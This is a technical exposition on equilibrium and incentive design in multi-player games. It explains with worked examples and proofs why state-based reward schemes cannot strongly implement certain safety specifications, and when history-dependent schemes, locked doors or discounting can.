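# Memoryless and history-dependent incentives in games: which safety specifications state-based rewards can implement

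## Games, safety specifications and reward schemes

Incentive design for games is the study of how an outside party, the designer (many papers write "principal"), can add rewards or taxes to an existing game so that self-interested players behave as the designer chooses. The players may be programs, robots, firms or people, and play continues step after step with no fixed end. A state-based, or memoryless, scheme rewards players according to the current state of the game alone, for example 2 units for every hour a robot spends at its charging point. A history-dependent scheme can give different rewards in the same state depending on what happened earlier.

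The difference between state-based and history-dependent rewards matters most for safety specifications, which are requirements such as "never enter this room" that a single violation breaks permanently. A reward that depends only on where a robot is now is the same whether the robot has always obeyed the rule or broke it an hour ago. State-based schemes therefore cannot implement some safety specifications.

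The difficulty appears even in a very small game. One robot moves between a permitted room, g, and a forbidden room, b. It starts in g and at every step picks the room for the next step. Each step in g is worth 0 to the robot, and each step in b is worth 5. The designer's specification is that the robot never enters b.

### Arenas, runs and strategies

Computer scientists separate what can happen in a game, which they call the arena, from what the players want. An arena consists of the players, a finite set of states with one initial state, the actions open to each player, and a transition function that takes the current state and one action per player and returns the next state. It also labels each state with the basic facts that are true there, which specifications can refer to. All players act at the same time, and transitions are not random. The two-room arena has one player, the states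 g and b, and two actions, "go to g" and "go to b", both available in both rooms. Adding the rewards 0 and 5 turns this arena into a game.

A run is the infinite sequence of states and actions that results when all players follow their strategies. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) models a strategy as a transducer, which is a finite-state machine with output. The machine can have any finite number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. An output rule assigns an action to each internal state, and an update rule moves the machine to its next internal state once all players have acted.

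For the robot, "always go to g" needs one internal state. "Enter b once, come back, and stay in g for ever" needs two. The machine outputs "go to b" in its starting state, then moves to a second state, where it always outputs "go to g". The run is g, b, g, g, g and so on. This strategy is not memoryless, because the robot leaves g at the first step but stays there later. Since the machines and the arena are finite and nothing is random, every run eventually returns to an earlier combination of states, so it consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop.

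A collection of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone. With one player, this means that the strategy is optimal, but even with two, an equilibrium can have a bad outcome, as an example from Gutierrez and colleagues shows. Two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a grid three squares wide and two high, so that their paths cross. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and each arrival at its next target corner adds 3. The shortest trip takes two moves and passes through either of the two middle squares, so a robot gains 1 every two moves, an average of 1/2 per move, by either route. The robots meet on every trip if they use the same middle square and never meet if they use different ones. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, since neither robot can do better than 1/2, and the robots' payoffs are the same in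 both.

### Two ways to add up rewards

A run is infinite, so a plain sum of rewards may be infinite too. The literature has two standard ways round this. The mean payoff of a reward sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ is the long-run average per step:

$$\mathrm{mp}(r) = \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} r_j$$

(The lower limit is there because the averages of an arbitrary sequence may swing for ever without settling.) The discounted payoff is a sum in which each later step weighs less, by a fixed factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

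$$\mathrm{disc}(r) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, illustrates mean payoff and discounted payoff with an automated solar plant that makes hydrogen. An owner who cares about the mean payoff does not mind a pause for cleaning, or even a long unproductive start, if the long-run average is good. An owner who discounts future output prefers a reasonable output soon to a promise of more in the distant future.

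If the robot enters b once and returns, its rewards are 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The average reward is 2.5 after two steps, 0.5 after ten and 0.005 after a thousand, and the mean payoff is 0, the same as for staying in g throughout. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted payoff is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, against 0 for staying in g.

Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, calls a game prefix-independent if adding any finite beginning to a run leaves every player's payoff unchanged. Mean-payoff games have this property, but discounted games do not, and their early steps can decide the outcome. In the two-room example with $\gamma = 0.9$, everything from step 20 onwards adds at most $50 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 6.1, to the robot's total, so a robot that has fallen further behind than that by step 20 can never catch up.

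### Always, eventually, and safety

Designers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" holds at a moment if p is true one step later. "Eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step, and "always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step. "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later step and p is true at every step before that. These operators can be combined. "Always eventually p" means that p is true infinitely often, because however far the run has gone, another p is still to come. "Eventually always p" means that p is true at every step from some point on. On the run g, b, g, g, g, …, judged from its first step, "next b" is true, "always g" is false and "eventually always g" is true. The designer's specification for the robot is "always not b".

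The word "safety" in this sense goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper about programs that run several processes at once. Lamport distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually stops if given correct input.

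*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized this idea. A specification is a safety specification if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation would satisfy it. For "always not b", the shortest bad prefix is g, b, and every other finite sequence containing b is also a bad prefix. A safety specification need not forbid any state. For example, "at most one visit to b" is a safety specification whose bad prefixes are the sequences with two separate visits to b. *Defining Liveness* also gives the example of first-come-first-served, where the bad event is serving someone ahead of an earlier request, so whether an act of serving is wrong depends on what came before it.

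A liveness specification is one that every finite beginning can be extended to satisfy. "Eventually b" and "infinitely often g" are both examples, but they differ in a way that matters for incentives. Removing the first two steps from g, b, g, g, g, … changes "eventually b" from true to false, whereas removing a finite beginning never changes whether "infinitely often g" holds. "Infinitely often" requirements are therefore prefix-independent, as is mean payoff.

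Plenty of specifications are neither pure safety nor pure liveness. "Stay out of the forbidden rooms until you reach the charger" prohibits one thing and demands another. Alpern and Schneider proved that every specification is the intersection of a safety specification and a liveness specification, and that only the trivial one, which allows everything, is both. It follows that where every sequence of states is possible, a safety specification that rules anything out cannot be prefix-independent. (If a specification is prefix-independent and some run satisfies it, one can attach that run to any finite beginning and the result still satisfies it. That makes it a liveness specification.)

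For the robot the four simplest kinds of run compare as follows.

| Run | Mean payoff | Discounted payoff, γ = 0.9 | Never b | b only finitely often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, g, g, g, … | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| g, b, g, g, … | 0 | 4.5 | no | yes |
| g, b, g, b, … | 2.5 | 23.7 | no | no |
| g, b, b, b, … | 5 | 45 | no | no |

### What the designer may change

In the model of Gutierrez and colleagues the designer has one instrument. For each player $i$ and each state $s$ the designer picks a whole number $\kappa_i(s)$, zero or more, and the player then receives $w_i(s) + \kappa_i(s)$ in that state, where $w_i(s)$ is the original reward. The states, the moves and the original rewards stay as they are. The designer also has a budget $\beta$, and the scheme must satisfy

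$$\sum_i \sum_s \kappa_i(s) \le \beta.$$

This sum counts each promised reward once, however often the player collects it. The budget therefore limits the posted rates but not the total the designer pays out over time. With a budget of 5, the designer of the two-room game has 21 possible schemes, one for each way of splitting at most 5 units between g and b.

On the grid, Gutierrez and colleagues attach one extra unit of reward to each of two moves on one robot's route through one middle square. This raises the average reward on that route from 1/2 to 1, and any other long-run behaviour earns less. A matching scheme steers the other robot through the other square. In every equilibrium of the new game, each robot ends up looping on its own route, so the robots no longer collide infinitely often. But an equilibrium run may start with any finite sequence of moves before the loop, and the robots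 can still collide during it. These early collisions are acceptable in the example, which counts an equilibrium as bad only if the robots meet infinitely often, but they would violate the specification "never collide".

Other models use taxes instead of bonuses, and some give the players goals that no payment can outweigh. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) gives each player a goal written in temporal logic and uses average cost only to break ties. A run that achieves the goal is worth at least 1 to the player, and a run that fails it is worth at most 0, so no tax can make a player give up a goal it could reach. The designer can influence only the player's choice among runs that all achieve the goal, or among runs that all fail it.

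Hyland and colleagues define a state-based scheme as a function of the current state and the current actions. Their history-dependent scheme is the same kind of finite-state machine as a player's strategy. It changes internal state as it reads the players' actions, and at each step it outputs a complete table of taxes for that step only. With such a scheme, the designer of the two-room game could, for instance, pay a bonus in g only until the robot first visits b. The designer sees the players' actions but not their strategies, so two strategies that produce the same run always incur the same taxes.

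This setting resembles mechanism design, the part of economics that deals with auctions and voting rules, and borrows some of its vocabulary. Gutierrez and colleagues call it "equilibrium design" because the designer starts from an existing game instead of writing one. The designer also cares first about a temporal property that the players ignore when they choose, whereas a mechanism designer judges a game by the players' payoffs. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that a scheme may treat players unfairly, rewarding some and not others, if that brings the property about. Much of mechanism design is about getting people to report private preferences truthfully, but in equilibrium design the designer knows the whole game, including the payoffs. That is a strong assumption, and it makes the impossibility results more striking because they hold even for a designer who knows everything.

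In separate work on norms, a regulator can disable actions during the game. A designer with that power could block access to b. The difficulty with safety arises when the designer can only reward or tax players.

### Weak and strong implementation

A game may have many equilibria, so "the players will satisfy the specification" can mean two things. A scheme weakly implements a specification if at least one Nash equilibrium of the modified game satisfies it. A scheme strongly implements a specification if the modified game has a Nash equilibrium and all its Nash equilibria satisfy the specification. Without the requirement that an equilibrium exist, a scheme that left the game with no equilibria would strongly implement every specification. Hyland and colleagues write "E-Nash" for weak implementation and "A-Nash" for strong.

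Suppose the robot maximises its mean payoff and the designer pays a bonus in g. If the bonus is below 5, the robot's best plan is to settle in b, so the scheme implements "never b" neither weakly nor strongly. If the bonus is exactly 5, every run has mean payoff 5 and every strategy is an equilibrium. The scheme then weakly implements "never b", because the specification holds in the equilibrium where the robot stays in g, but it fails in many others, including the one where the robot settles in b. If the bonus is 6, settling in b is no longer an equilibrium. Strong implementation still fails, because a robot that visits b once, briefly, still has a mean payoff of 6, so that strategy is also an equilibrium.

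With an unlimited budget, the same levelling trick works in any mean-payoff game. The designer tops up each player's rewards until every state is worth the same to that player. Nobody can then gain by deviating, so every run that the arena allows becomes an equilibrium outcome. Weak implementation is therefore trivial without a budget limit, which is one reason the model includes one. Hyland and colleagues use equal taxes in a similar way to show that, in their setting, state-based schemes can weakly implement whatever history-dependent schemes can. Whether a scheme has memory starts to matter when the designer wants a guarantee about every equilibrium.

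### Where the question comes from

The line of research began with single-round games. In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) studied players who each control some true-or-false variables and want a particular logical formula to be true. In one of their examples, player 1 needs q to be true, but player 2 controls q. Player 2 needs either q or r to be true, and making q true costs 10 while making r true is free. Without a tax, player 2 picks r and player 1 misses its goal. A tax that makes r cost more than q leads player 2 to pick q, and both reach their goals. No tax could get player 2 to make both variables false. Wooldridge and colleagues also defined weak and strong implementation for these games. The question of memory could not arise because the games have only one round.

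In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) moved the problem to infinite runs with mean payoffs and gave the designer a budget for state-based subsidies, set for each player and state. In 2023 Hyland and colleagues compared state-based and history-dependent taxes, and proved that history-dependent taxes can strongly implement specifications that state-based taxes cannot. Their proof used the specification "always, p exactly when q", which is a safety specification because any state where p and q differ in truth value completes a bad prefix.

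In the longer journal version of the 2019 paper, published in December 2024, Gutierrez and colleagues write that with rewards that depend only on the current state, "we cannot always design equilibria that implement safety specifications", because such specifications depend on the finite beginning of a run. They propose a transducer that reads the play and outputs a vector of rewards, one for each player, and they note that it resembles the reward machines already used in reinforcement learning. They also note that their algorithms do not carry over to transducers. The algorithms guess a state-based scheme and check it, which relies on there being only finitely many such schemes within a fixed budget. A transducer can have any number of internal states, so there are infinitely many candidates.

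## The proof that state-based rewards cannot rule out a temporary violation

In the two-room game, a bonus of 6 per step in g does not strongly implement "never b", because a brief visit to b leaves the robot's mean payoff unchanged. No other state-based scheme avoids this problem, and the argument applies to many larger games too.

### Every scheme for the two-room game

Let G be the total reward per step in g, including anything the designer adds, and let B be the total in b. Without a scheme, G is 0 and B is 5. A state-based scheme changes only these two numbers.

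Every run ends in a loop, so its mean payoff equals the average reward over one pass through that loop. Hyland (2026) proves this in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* by splitting the average into two parts. The rewards before the loop have a fixed sum, so their contribution shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, leaving only the loop's average. The robot's strategy is therefore optimal exactly when its loop has the highest possible average reward, however the run begins.

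| Scheme | Optimal runs | Weakly implements "never b" | Strongly implements "never b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| G < B | all runs that settle in b | no | no |
| G = B | all runs | yes | no |
| G > B | all runs that settle in g | yes | no |

A run settles in g if the robot is in g at every step from some point on. When G is greater than B, the runs g, g, g, … and g, b, g, g, … both settle in g and are both equilibria, so the designer gets a good equilibrium but no guarantee that the robot avoids b. The visit to b can also be long. With G = 6 and B = 5, a robot that spends its first million steps after leaving g in b loses a million units in total compared with staying in g. Its average is about 5.999 after a billion steps and 6 in the limit.

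Taxing the move itself does not help. Suppose the designer charges the robot a million units every time it goes from g to b. If the robot makes the move only once, its average tax is 1 unit per step after a million steps and 0.001 after a billion, and the average tends to zero. The tax does discourage the robot from going back and forth forever, because then the charge recurs. Hyland turns this into an exact test for taxes that depend on the current state and actions. If two runs both achieve a player's goal, or both fail it, such a tax can reverse the player's preference between them only if some combination of state and actions occurs with a different frequency in the two runs' loops. The runs g, g, g, … and g, b, g, g, … have the same loop, so no such tax can distinguish between them.

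A robot that cares only about its mean payoff is indifferent between the two runs, even though it loses a unit by visiting b when G is 6. A discounted payoff would reflect that loss, and a sensible robot would probably skip the visit anyway. But strong implementation requires the incentives to exclude the bad run, which they don't do if the robot is indifferent.

### The general argument

The two-room game is one case of a conflict between safety specifications and prefix-independence. If every sequence of states is possible, and some sequences satisfy a safety specification while others violate it, then the specification cannot be prefix-independent. Adding a bad prefix u to the start of a satisfying sequence v gives a sequence uv that violates the specification.

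The same step works against reward schemes, because mean payoff is prefix-independent. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, note this property when they define the payoff, and Hyland and colleagues cite them for it. To see why it holds, put k extra steps with total reward R in front of a run with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$. After n steps (with n greater than k) the average is

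$$\frac{R}{n} + \frac{n-k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{j=0}^{n-k-1} r_j.$$

As n grows, R/n goes to 0 and (n − k)/n goes to 1. What remains is the average of the original run.

In a one-player game with any state-based scheme, let v be an optimal run and let u be a bad prefix of the safety specification. If the player can follow u and then continue with v, the run uv has the same mean payoff as v. It is therefore also optimal, but it violates the specification, so strong implementation fails regardless of the size of the rewards.

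The "if" matters because an arena, unlike the set of all infinite sequences, may not let the player move from the last state of u to the first state of v. In the two-room game the robot can make this move because both doors stay open. If the door of b locked behind the robot, g, b, g, g, … would not be a run. With a bonus of 6 in g, entering b would then earn the robot 5 per step forever instead of 6, so the scheme would strongly implement "never b".

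For one player, the proof shows that no state-based scheme strongly implements a safety specification if the player can violate it and then return to the starting state. The argument also works if, after the violation, the player can only reach some other state from which the best mean payoff is as high as it was at the start. Whether such a state exists may depend on the rewards, but whether the player can return to the start depends only on the arena, so a possible return rules out every state-based scheme.

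### Several players

With several players, equal payoffs are no longer enough for the proof, because a detour through a violation takes the players to states they would not otherwise have visited. In one of those states, a player may do better by not returning.

Gutierrez and colleagues use two definitions to give an exact condition for a run to be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. The punishment value $\mathrm{pun}_i(s)$ is the highest mean payoff that player $i$ can get from state $s$ onwards when all the other players work against it. A step of the run, which consists of a state and the actions the players choose there, is z-secure for player $i$ if player $i$ cannot reach a next state with a punishment value above $z$ for itself by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs.

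Their theorem covers runs that consist of a finite beginning and a loop. Such a run is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if and only if there is a number $z_i$ for each player $i$, chosen from that player's punishment values, such that:

- every step of the run is $z_i$-secure for player $i$, and
- player $i$'s payoff on the run is at least $z_i$.

The proof in one direction is short. If a player could leave the run for a state where it was sure of more than the run gives it, it would do so, and the run would not be an equilibrium outcome. For the other direction, suppose that both conditions hold. All players follow the run until someone leaves it, and the others then punish that player for ever. The deviator gets at most $z_i$, which is no more than it would have got by staying on the run. The punishers can use a memoryless strategy once they know whom to punish. (A Nash equilibrium does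 not require that punishing be in the punishers' own interest, so even a threat that would hurt them counts.)

Suppose the players first take a detour that violates the specification and returns to the starting state, and then follow an equilibrium run. The detour does not change anyone's mean payoff, so the condition on payoffs still holds. The whole run, including the detour, is then an equilibrium outcome if no player can leave the detour for a state where it could guarantee itself more than its payoff on the original run.

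In the grid example, where bonuses steer two robots through different middle squares, every detour passes this test. Each robot's rewards depend only on its own movements, so the other robot cannot force its average reward below 1. With the bonuses in place, neither robot can average more than 1, so each robot's punishment value is 1 in every state. Every step is therefore secure, and the robots can collide any finite number of times before they settle into their separate loops.

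A different game shows how a detour can fail. Two players start in room g. At each step in g, player 1 decides whether they both stay or move to room b. From b, player 2 decides whether they return to g or move to room c, which they can never leave. Each step in g is worth 1 to both players, and steps in b or c are worth 0. The designer wants the players never to enter b. Without a scheme, g, b, g, g, … is an equilibrium outcome, since both players get 1 and neither can do better.

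Suppose the designer now offers player 2 a reward of 2 per step in c. Once in b, player 2 can guarantee itself 2 by going to c, more than the 1 it gets by returning to g. The step back to g is no longer secure, so g, b, g, g, … is not an equilibrium outcome. Neither is g, b, c, c, …, because player 1 gets 0 there and could get 1 by staying in g. The only equilibrium run stays in g forever. This state-based scheme therefore strongly implements "never b" even though player 2 can return from b to g, and the designer never has to pay the reward.

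If a game's only player can return after a violation, every scheme of state-based rewards fails, but with several players a scheme may succeed by giving one of them a reason not to return. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore need the word "always" in their statement that state-based rewards cannot always implement safety specifications.

Strong implementation also requires the game to have an equilibrium. Ummels and Wojtczak describe two-player games with simultaneous moves and mean payoffs in which no equilibrium exists, even if players can randomise. They also cite an earlier proof that an equilibrium always exists when players move in turn, as they do in the three-room game.

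### A published example with two players

Hyland and colleagues use a game with four states and two players to prove that history-dependent taxes can do more than state-based ones. Player 1 chooses between actions a and b, and player 2 between c and d. Their choices matter only in the starting state, $s_0$, where the propositions p and q are both false.

| Actions in $s_0$ | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | True in the next state |
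|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 2 | 0 | p and q |
| b and c | 0 | 2 | p and q |
| a and c | 0 | 0 | only one of p and q |
| b and d | 2 | 2 | only one of p and q |

Every action in the other three states leads back to $s_0$ at no cost. The state where p and q are both true is $s_1$. Each player's goal is "always eventually p", and among runs that achieve it, a player prefers the one with the lowest average cost. The designer's specification is "always, p exactly when q", so the players must never enter either of the two states where only one proposition is true.

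Suppose that some state-based tax gives the game an equilibrium that satisfies the specification. The equilibrium's run alternates between $s_0$ and $s_1$. The players could instead begin by choosing a and c, which takes them to a forbidden state, and return to $s_0$ on the next step. They then play their original strategies from the beginning, whatever happened in the first two steps. A player who deviates during those two steps still ends up in $s_0$, facing the same opponent strategy as in the original equilibrium, so it cannot do better than its original payoff. The two added steps leave both average costs unchanged, and p still becomes true infinitely often. The new strategies are therefore also an equilibrium, and their run violates the specification.

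The published proof is shorter and relies on the claim that, because of prefix-independence, no change in the costs eliminates any equilibrium in which the players visit the forbidden states finitely often. Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A tax of 100 on player 2 whenever the players choose a and d in $s_0$ makes a loop on that pair too expensive for player 2 to be an equilibrium, with or without a detour at the start. But the proposition requires only that a state-based tax cannot eliminate all the equilibria with a detour while keeping one without a detour, which is true.

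The history-dependent tax is a machine with three internal states. A state-based scheme is the special case with one internal state, as Najib and Perelli (2024) point out for subsidies in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)*. The machine charges nothing in its starting state. If the players choose a and d, or b and c, it moves to a second state, where it also charges nothing, and returns to the start one step later, when the players return to $s_0$. If they choose a and c, or b and d, it moves to a third state, where it stays and charges each player an extra 3 per step, whatever they do.

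Each player now has an average cost of at least 3 per step in any run that violates the specification. Either player can avoid this by changing only its own strategy. The opponent's strategy is a finite machine without randomness, so the player can work out what the opponent will do at each visit to $s_0$ and choose the action that leads to $s_1$. Player 2, for instance, chooses d whenever player 1 is about to choose a, and c whenever player 1 is about to choose b. The player who deviates then achieves its goal and incurs a cost of at most 2 every second step, an average of 1 or less per step. Both players therefore have a profitable deviation from every violating run, so no such run is an equilibrium outcome.

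We still need to show that the taxed game has an equilibrium. Let player 1 always choose a and player 2 always choose d. Player 2 pays nothing, so it cannot do better. Player 1 pays 2 at every visit to $s_0$, but switching to b would cost the same 2 and also trigger the permanent tax. Neither player gains by deviating, so these strategies form an equilibrium, and the resulting run satisfies the specification.

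In the 2026 thesis, Hyland restates the proposition with the same game, the same tax and nearly the same proof. Hyland adds an explanation of the mechanism: under a state-based tax, the average cost depends on how often each combination of state and actions occurs in the long run, not on the order in which they occur.

Both versions make a minor error in stating that any pair of strategies whose run alternates between $s_0$ and $s_1$ is an equilibrium of the taxed game. Suppose that player 1 always chooses a, while player 2 chooses d until player 1 chooses b in $s_1$, and always chooses c after that. The run alternates, and player 1 pays an average of 1. If player 1 instead chose b in $s_1$, where it is free, and kept choosing b, player 2 would switch to c and player 1 would pay nothing. This pair is therefore not an equilibrium. The proposition still holds, because it needs only one good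 equilibrium, and the strategies that always choose a and d form one.

### What an unlimited budget can buy

Gutierrez and colleagues remark that an unlimited fund would make some problems trivial, because the designer could always give the players an incentive to satisfy the specification, provided that some run satisfies it. For weak implementation this is correct, because the designer can level each player's rewards across all states, at a cost of

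$$\sum_i \sum_s \left(\max_t w_i(t) - w_i(s)\right),$$

where $w_i(s)$ is player $i$'s original reward in state $s$. This comes to 5 in the two-room game.

The remark holds only for players who care about nothing except rewards. In the setting of Hyland and colleagues, no tax can outweigh a goal, so if the robot had the goal "eventually b", even weak implementation of "never b" would be impossible.

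The remark is wrong for strong implementation, and the two-room game is a counterexample. A bonus of a million per step in g fails for the same reason as a bonus of 6. Each step in b forfeits more reward, but any finite number of such steps still has no effect on the average. Gutierrez and colleagues also study how to find the smallest budget that makes strong implementation possible, but no budget is large enough for "never b" in the two-room game.

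State-based rewards can implement some specifications that are not about safety. A bonus of 6 in g strongly implements "b only finitely often", since every optimal run then settles in g. But state-based rewards cannot implement every prefix-independent specification. If the designer wants the robot to visit both rooms infinitely often, rewards for states alone cannot guarantee it, because whatever the values of G and B, at least one optimal run stays in a single room from some point on. Paying 10 for every move from one room to the other would solve this problem, since the robot's best plan would then be to alternate forever. Rewards and taxes on actions cannot guarantee "never b" either, because the robot can still enter b once without changing its average.

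## Which safety specifications state-based rewards can and cannot implement

No state-based scheme guarantees "never b" in the two-room game if the doors stay open and the robot maximises its mean payoff. One can if the layout of the rooms keeps the robot from going back, or if the robot discounts future rewards. Even then, state-based rewards cannot implement some other specifications, because obeying them requires memory that an optimal strategy never needs.

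### Violations that the arena cannot undo

A lock on the door of b makes strong implementation of "never b" possible because a robot that enters b can no longer reach the best loop. More generally, for a single player who maximises mean payoff, a state-based scheme can strongly implement "never enter a forbidden state" if and only if the arena contains a loop that the player can reach from the start but not after visiting a forbidden state.

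Such a loop is enough. If the designer raises the total reward in every state of the loop to the same number M, above every other reward in the arena, then a run has mean payoff M only if it eventually stays in those states forever. A run that has visited a forbidden state can never reach them, so every optimal run obeys the rule. Conversely, if some state-based scheme works, the player cannot reach the loop of any optimal run after visiting a forbidden state. Otherwise, that detour would also be optimal, and the scheme would fail.

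By this test, b can lead to many other rooms, as long as none of them leads back to g. A lock that reopens after a million steps does not help, because the robot can wait and then return to g.

The arena may also record the violation. Suppose a paper seal across the door of b tears when the robot first goes through. The robot can still walk back to g, but the game now has two states for that room, "g with the seal intact" and "g with the seal torn". The designer sets the reward to 6 in the first state and 0 in the second. A robot that has torn the seal can then get at most 5 per step, by settling in b, so every optimal run leaves the seal intact. If the robot can mend the seal, it can return to the first state after a violation, and every state-based scheme fails.

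Whether a specification needs a history-dependent scheme depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. State-based rewards fail in the open-door game because the game's state omits one fact about the past.

### Players who discount

With discounting, a total reward G above 5 per step in g strongly implements "never b" even when both doors are open. In any run that visits b, replacing a step in b at time k with a step in g adds $\gamma^k (G-5) > 0$ to the payoff. The run that always stays in g is therefore better than every other run.

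The same reasoning applies to any set of forbidden states in any one-player arena where the player can avoid them. The designer raises the reward in every permitted state to a common value M, which is higher than the reward in any forbidden state. The payoff then reaches its maximum, M/(1 − γ), only on runs that never enter a forbidden state.

This guarantee protects against late violations only if the robot maximises exactly, because strong implementation counts any loss, however small. With G = 6 and γ = 0.9, a one-step visit to b reduces the robot's total discounted reward by 0.9 if it happens at step 1, about 0.12 at step 20 and less than 0.00003 at step 100. A robot that ignored losses below 0.01 could move into b permanently from step 66 onwards, and raising G from 6 to 1,000 would only postpone that to step 132.

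Discounting is also not enough when several players have to coordinate. Suppose two players stay in g if both press x, while any other combination sends them to b for one step. If both always press y, neither can keep the pair out of b by switching to x alone. Always pressing y is therefore an equilibrium whatever the rewards for g and b, so state-based rewards cannot strongly implement "never b". A large enough tax on pressing y would strongly implement it.

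### Specifications that every memoryless strategy violates

Discounting solves the problem of the brief visit, but there is another kind of specification that state-based rewards cannot implement under either payoff. Suppose a robot is in a hub with two exits, east and west. At every visit it must leave by one exit, and from either side it returns to the hub one step later. The designer wants the robot never to take the same exit twice in a row. This is a safety specification because its bad prefixes are the sequences in which the robot does so.

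Let E and W be the total rewards on the east and west sides. If E and W differ, a discounting robot always goes to the side with the larger total, because replacing any trip to the other side raises its payoff. If E = W, all runs are equally good, including those that repeat an exit. Strong implementation therefore fails for all values of E and W, while setting E = W gives weak implementation. The same holds for mean payoff, where the robot compares the average reward of the hub–east loop with that of the hub–west loop. Adding rewards for the action of leaving east or west doesn't change this, because the designer still has just one number for each exit.

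The general reason is that a single player with state-based rewards always has an optimal memoryless strategy. For mean payoff, any loop that passes through a state twice can be split there into two shorter loops. The average of the whole loop lies between the averages of the two parts, so at least one part is as good as the whole. Repeated splitting leads to a simple loop, one that passes through no state twice, with the highest average in the arena. The player can reach this loop without repeating a state and then circle it forever, so it never has to take two different actions in the same state.

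For discounted payoff, let V(s) be the highest payoff the player can get from state s onwards. These values satisfy

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where r(s) is the reward in s and the maximum runs over the states that the player can reach in one step. A player who always moves to a next state with the highest V gets the best possible payoff, and that rule looks only at the current state.

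Therefore, if every memoryless strategy violates a specification, at least one optimal strategy violates it under any state-based scheme. In the hub, both memoryless strategies ("always east" and "always west") repeat an exit on the second trip. This obstacle would remain if the robot discounted rewards instead of maximizing mean payoff. A single loss would then affect its payoff, but state-based rewards cannot penalize an exit for being a repeat.

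The argument is weaker with several players because a game may have no memoryless equilibrium. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) cites an earlier game that has no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even though players move in turn, nothing is random, and each player's payoff depends only on which final state the play reaches or whether it cycles forever. A specification that every memoryless strategy violates might therefore still hold in every equilibrium of some game with several players.

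Alluwaym and colleagues add their own example, in which six players in a circle pass a token to a neighbour at each move. Every second player wants the token to leave its neighbourhood (its own place and the two next to it), and the other three want it never to leave theirs. No combination of deterministic memoryless strategies is an equilibrium from every starting place. If players may randomise, memoryless equilibria exist in this game, as they do in all games with discounted payoffs. Under discounting, a designer who must also allow for randomised strategies therefore faces the same obstacle again, because a robot that tosses a coin at each visit to the hub will sooner or later repeat an exit.

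### An exact test for each payoff

When there is one player and the designer can reward actions as well as states, the two obstacles combine into a pair of tests. These tests apply to any specification, not only safety specifications.

- Under discounted payoff, strong implementation is possible if and only if some memoryless strategy satisfies the specification.
- Under mean payoff, it is possible if and only if the player can reach a simple loop such that every run ending in that loop satisfies the specification.

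With discounted rewards, if a memoryless strategy satisfies the specification, the designer can assign reward M to the action it chooses in each state and a smaller reward to every other action. Only a player who follows the strategy from the start receives M at every step, so the run it produces is the only optimal one. If no memoryless strategy satisfies the specification, any such reward scheme fails, because some memoryless strategy is always optimal, and following it violates the specification.

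For mean payoff, the designer can make each step around the chosen loop worth M and every other step worth less, so the optimal runs are exactly those that end in the loop. Conversely, every reward scheme has an optimal memoryless strategy that ends in a simple loop, and every other run that ends in the same loop is also optimal. If one of those runs violates the specification, strong implementation fails.

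The second test is stricter than the first because discounting requires only one good run, while mean payoff requires every possible beginning to be harmless. "Never b" with open doors passes the first test but fails the second, and the hub specification fails both.

The second test also explains why "infinitely often" requirements suit mean payoff. They are prefix-independent, so if one run ending in a given loop satisfies such a requirement, every run ending in that loop does too. For example, a bonus of 6 in g strongly implements "infinitely often g". Gutierrez and colleagues give special attention to General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), specifications, which have the form "if these conditions all hold infinitely often, then those conditions do too", as in "if requests keep arriving, the robot keeps delivering".

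State-based rewards still cannot implement some "infinitely often" requirements. For example, the designer might want the hub robot to use both exits infinitely often. No finite detour can spoil a good run, but no simple loop passes through both exits, so rewards for states and actions leave the robot with an optimal run that uses only one exit.

### Cautious behaviour

Some specifications mention the past but can be satisfied without memory. Suppose a robot moves freely between three rooms, g, a and b, and must never enter b after it has been in a, perhaps because a is a dusty workshop and b is a clean room. Whether a step into b breaks this rule depends on history, but the reward in b need not. If every visit to b is penalized, a robot that maximizes reward will never enter b, and so will never break the rule.

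If the designer rewards a discounting robot most in room g, the robot stays there and never enters a or b. This state-based scheme therefore strongly implements the specification that the robot never enter b after a. But it also rules out much that the specification allows, such as visiting b every day without ever entering a.

The designer can be somewhat less strict. Equal rewards in g and b, with a lower reward in a, let the robot use the clean room freely but keep it out of the workshop. Equal rewards in g and a, with a lower reward in b, let it use the workshop freely but keep it out of the clean room. But no state-based scheme can make every permitted run optimal without also making the forbidden move from a to b optimal. If visiting a and visiting b both earn the robot as much as staying in g, then all three rooms have the same reward, and the robot loses nothing by going from a to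 b.

Strong implementation requires every equilibrium to satisfy the specification, but some runs that satisfy it may not be equilibria. Research on single decision-makers has studied the more demanding task of making every behaviour in a chosen set optimal and all others suboptimal. For some sets, no state-based reward can do this.

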